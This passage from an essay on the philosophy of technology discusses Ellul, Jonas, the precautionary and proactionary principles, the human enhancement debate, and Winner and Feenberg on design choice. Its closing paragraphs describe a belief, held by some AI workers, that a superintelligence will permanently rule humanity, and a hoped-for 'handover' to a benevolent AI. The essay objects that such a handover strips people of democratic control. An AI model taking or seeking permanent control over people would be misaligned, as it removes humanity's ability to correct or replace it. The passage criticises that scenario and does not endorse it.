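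In his last chapter, Ellul discusses forecasts for the year 2000 that American and Russian scientists had made in the weekly *L'Express* in 1960. They expected that all food would be synthetic, disease and famine would be gone, and world population would have quadrupled and then levelled off. Machines would send knowledge directly into people's nervous systems, and natural reproduction would be forbidden. Ellul thought nobody could laugh at such ideas now that Nobel Prize winners held them. All of these forecasts failed. Population, for example, only doubled and was still growing. The failures show that Ellul trusted scientists' forecasts too much and that society does not adopt everything scientists think possible, but they do not refute his claim that technique grows by itself.

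A deeper problem is that a method's efficiency depends on the goal. A car without seat belts is cheaper to build but less efficient at transporting people safely. If a government makes the manufacturer pay for injuries, the cheaper design may no longer be the cheapest to sell. People can therefore influence which methods are adopted by changing which costs producers must pay. Ellul also left some room for human choice, writing in his foreword to the American edition that his forecast would fail if enough people became aware of the threat and asserted their freedom. Kaczynski, who drew on Ellul, thought people would have to destroy the industrial system to be free.

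### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, thought people could and should restrain technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier ethics had dealt mainly with people who lived near one another at the same time. Modern technology can affect people centuries from now, who cannot vote or complain about it today. He therefore proposed a new duty to act only in ways that allow genuine human life to continue.

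*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's rule that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". Jonas lets people risk their own lives, and he lets a political leader sometimes risk a nation's future to prevent a terrible evil. But he lets nobody risk humanity's future to make life better, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

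He also held that when the stakes are this high, a forecast of harm should count for more than a forecast of benefit. Evolution's small steps leave room for many mistakes, but technology takes large steps that people may be unable to reverse. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining a loss to find out what is worth protecting. For example, people may not know what they value about being human until they picture a world without it.

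This rule is much stricter than weighing harms against benefits. If we count only people now alive, delaying a cure for every cause of death by ten years is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about seven percentage points. Jonas would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction. He also doubted that the end of death would be a benefit, because without deaths there could be hardly any births, and the world would lose the fresh view that each new generation brings.

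The usual objection is that inaction has victims too. Jonas has a partial answer, because his rule protects only humanity as a whole and so does not forbid a risky operation or a new drug. But inaction can also endanger humanity as a whole. Suppose a research programme has a one in a thousand chance of causing a plague that kills everyone, while without the research a natural plague has a three in a thousand chance of doing so. If the research would reliably prevent the natural plague, going ahead carries a third of the risk. Yet the rule as written forbids both choices, because each puts human existence at risk. To choose between them, people have to estimate how likely the research is to succeed, which means giving favourable forecasts their proper weight.

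A rule for relinquishing dangerous technologies also needs a way to exclude far-fetched fears. People can imagine almost any invention leading to the end of the world, so a rule that counted every such scenario would forbid nearly everything. Relinquishment works best when scientists can describe a plausible mechanism for the harm and people would lose little by giving up the technology, as with mirror bacteria.

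### Precaution and More's alternative

Many scholars credit Jonas with the philosophical basis for the precautionary principle, which appears in several environmental treaties. Its versions differ widely. Max More, who had already answered Joy's essay by 2004, writes in *The Proactionary Principle* that he began drafting an opposing rule that year after an online summit of the Extropy Institute. The table compares the rules and applies each to mirror bacteria.

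| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Result for mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas (1979) | An action gambles with humanity's existence or essence | Do not take the gamble | Do not make them |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | There is a threat of serious or irreversible damage | Do not delay cost-effective protection because of uncertainty | Restrict them now, since this costs little |
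| Wingspread Declaration (1999) | There is a threat of any harm to health or the environment | Take precautions, and make supporters of the activity bear the burden of proof | Do not make them unless somebody shows they are safe |
| More (2005) | Harm is both severe and significantly probable | Keep restrictions in proportion, and make supporters of the restriction bear the burden of proof | Depends on whether the probability counts as significant |

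More's main complaint is that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst result of acting and assume that not acting is harmless. A ban on a pesticide, for example, may remove a small risk of cancer but make fruit and vegetables more expensive, so that people eat less of them and more people get cancer. In the 2005 version, he says that if people had applied the principle widely, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is a good argument against the Wingspread version of the principle, which applies to any threat of harm, but a much weaker one against the Rio version, which calls only for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

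More also thinks it is wrong to make innovators prove that their products are safe. But drug companies already have to do something like this before they can sell a new medicine. The requirement can delay good drugs, as he would point out, but it has not stopped medical progress.

More's principle has the opposite weakness, because it gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones and immediate threats priority over distant ones. The worst dangers Joy describes are hypothetical and distant until it is too late to prevent them. More also prefers the common law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. This encourages care when there are survivors to sue and a company with enough money to pay them, but after an extinction there would be no survivors and no company. People can learn from experience if they can correct their mistakes,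 so it makes sense to put more of the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something irreversible.

Bostrom (2005) wrote in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative. Bostrom shared More's enthusiasm for improving human beings, but More wanted to remove this burden of proof.

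### Altering human beings

In his paper, Bostrom mainly defended human enhancement, the use of technology to give people better health, longer lives or greater abilities. He thought people might become "posthuman" if this went far enough. Several critics feared that something valuable would be lost even if the technology were safe.

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, wrote that people need a particular respect for the nature they have been given. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Kass predicted that complete technical mastery of human nature would lead to mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings". He thought humanity would become "a contented cow" at the moment of victory. He cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as an illustration.

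Bostrom replied that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature includes a capacity for murder and genocide. If nature were a reliable guide, people would have to accept all of these. He pointed out that the citizens of Huxley's novel are not enhanced, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most citizens' minds. The novel is therefore a better argument against tyranny than against enhancement.

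This answers Kass's appeal to nature but not all of his worry. The novel's lower classes don't mind their position, because their rulers designed them to be content. If people could choose their own desires, some might make themselves content with very little, even without a tyrant. Bostrom admits that some people would choose badly, but says education and persuasion are better remedies than a ban.

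The two sides also mean different things by "dignity". Reason's *On Human Dignity* reports that Kass distinguished the dignity of a flourishing life, with its virtues and excellence, from the dignity that belongs to members of the human species. Bostrom similarly distinguishes excellence from moral status, the right to basic respect, and argues that posthumans could have both. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhanced people would cause others to lose moral status. Bostrom answered that Western societies had already extended full status to women, people of other races and men without property, without taking it from anyone else.

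George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi feared that posthumans might enslave or kill ordinary people, or that ordinary people might attack first. Bostrom thought there would be a continuous range of abilities instead of two hostile species. He observed that the tallest 90 percent of people could already gang up on the shortest 10 percent, but they don't. The comparison works for modest enhancements but less well for a mind that could defeat everyone else together. Bostrom treats that case separately, and says the creator would have a special duty to ensure that the new being is humane.

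In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that children can reject the upbringing their parents gave them but cannot contest a genetic design. Somebody whose parents had chosen their talents might not feel like the author of their own life or see the designer as an equal. Jonas had similarly complained that genetic planning gives people alive now power over future people, who will have to live with the results.

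Bostrom replied that no child chooses its genes, so a designed child has as much choice as one whose genes came by chance. Better health and intelligence would give it more choices. He added that people in the 1970s had wrongly predicted psychological damage to children conceived through in vitro fertilisation.

These are good replies about what the child can do, but Habermas was also asking how people would relate to one another. Nobody designs a chance result, and IVF alone does not let parents select a child's talents. Bostrom replied to Jonas that later generations could undo any change they disliked, but a child designed to be obedient might never want to. Habermas's objection is therefore strongest when parents choose a child's character or goals, and weakest when they prevent a serious disease.

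The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that much of the meaning of running a marathon, for example, comes from not knowing what one can do, and that a runner with engineered muscles could not tell whose achievement it was. He also expected an arms race between parents, in which each new improvement would make older children obsolete. Individual parents can do little about this race. If every child grew ten centimetres taller, nobody would have an advantage, but a parent who refused would have a short child. One child's resistance to malaria, by contrast, does not make another child worse off. Bostrom's case for leaving such decisions to parents is therefore much stronger for health than for advantages that depend on being ahead of others.

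### Winner, Feenberg and the choice of designs

Ellul and Kurzweil both come close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Winner and Feenberg reject the idea that technology can follow only one path.

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argues that people should judge machines by the forms of power they embody as well as by their efficiency and side effects. He distinguishes two ways machines can embody power, one of which is through a design that settles an issue in a community. In the 1880s, for example, Cyrus McCormick's Chicago factory installed expensive moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. According to Winner, the purpose was to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, and the factory abandoned the machines three years later, after the union's defeat.

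Winner's most famous example is less well supported. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who depended on public transport. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the parkways were closed to commercial traffic anyway and other routes led to the beaches. Moses may have wanted to keep these people out, but the bridges probably mattered less than Winner thought.

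Winner argues that other technologies require or strongly favour a particular kind of political order, however people design them. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command, even in a democracy. This is another reason to consider relinquishment. If a technology were safe only under the constant surveillance that Bostrom described, choosing it would also mean choosing the surveillance, and people might reasonably refuse both.

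Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, objects that Heidegger and Ellul treat technology as a single thing with a fixed character, which leaves people little to do except change their attitude. He argues that several designs will usually work, and that the choice between them reflects the interests of whoever chooses. For example, exploding boilers on American steamboats killed or injured thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century, but owners resisted rules that would cost them money, and Congress did not impose strict ones until 1852. Manufacturers then had to use thicker walls and safety valves, which engineers now consider part of a proper boiler rather than a loss of efficiency.

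Users can also change a technology. The French telephone authority intended its Minitel terminals mainly for looking up information, but subscribers turned them into a way to chat. Feenberg wants to give workers, users and citizens more influence from the start, so that a design reflects more than the aims of managers and owners.

His argument fits some of the technologies Joy feared. Drexler's fixed factories would make much the same products as his earlier assemblers, but without machines that could reproduce in the wild. This possibility fits neither Joy's choice between developing nanotechnology and giving it up nor Kurzweil's picture of a stream flowing past every obstacle. However, engineers proposed this redesign themselves, without any democratic process.

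Determinists still have two good replies. First, the steamboat rules applied to every American owner, so none gained by keeping a dangerous boiler. No government can impose rules on rival states that way, so competition may leave states with less choice than Feenberg's examples suggest. Second, the rules came after decades of explosions. Waiting for accidents would be too late with the technologies Joy feared most, so people would have to agree on a safer design beforehand.

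In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a strong form of determinism that Teslo encountered among people who work on AI in San Francisco. One employee of a large AI company expected a superintelligence to rule people permanently. He did not want this but thought nobody could stop it. Some people there consider a "handover" to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

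The objection to permanently handing control to an AI applies even if the AI keeps everyone healthy and rich, so making AI safe would not answer it. The title of Hanania (2026), *Humans Were Never in Control*, suggests the reply that humans have no control to lose. No person or government has ever directed the whole of history, but people have been able to remove bad rulers and change the rules for boilers. After a permanent handover, they could do neither without the AI's permission.
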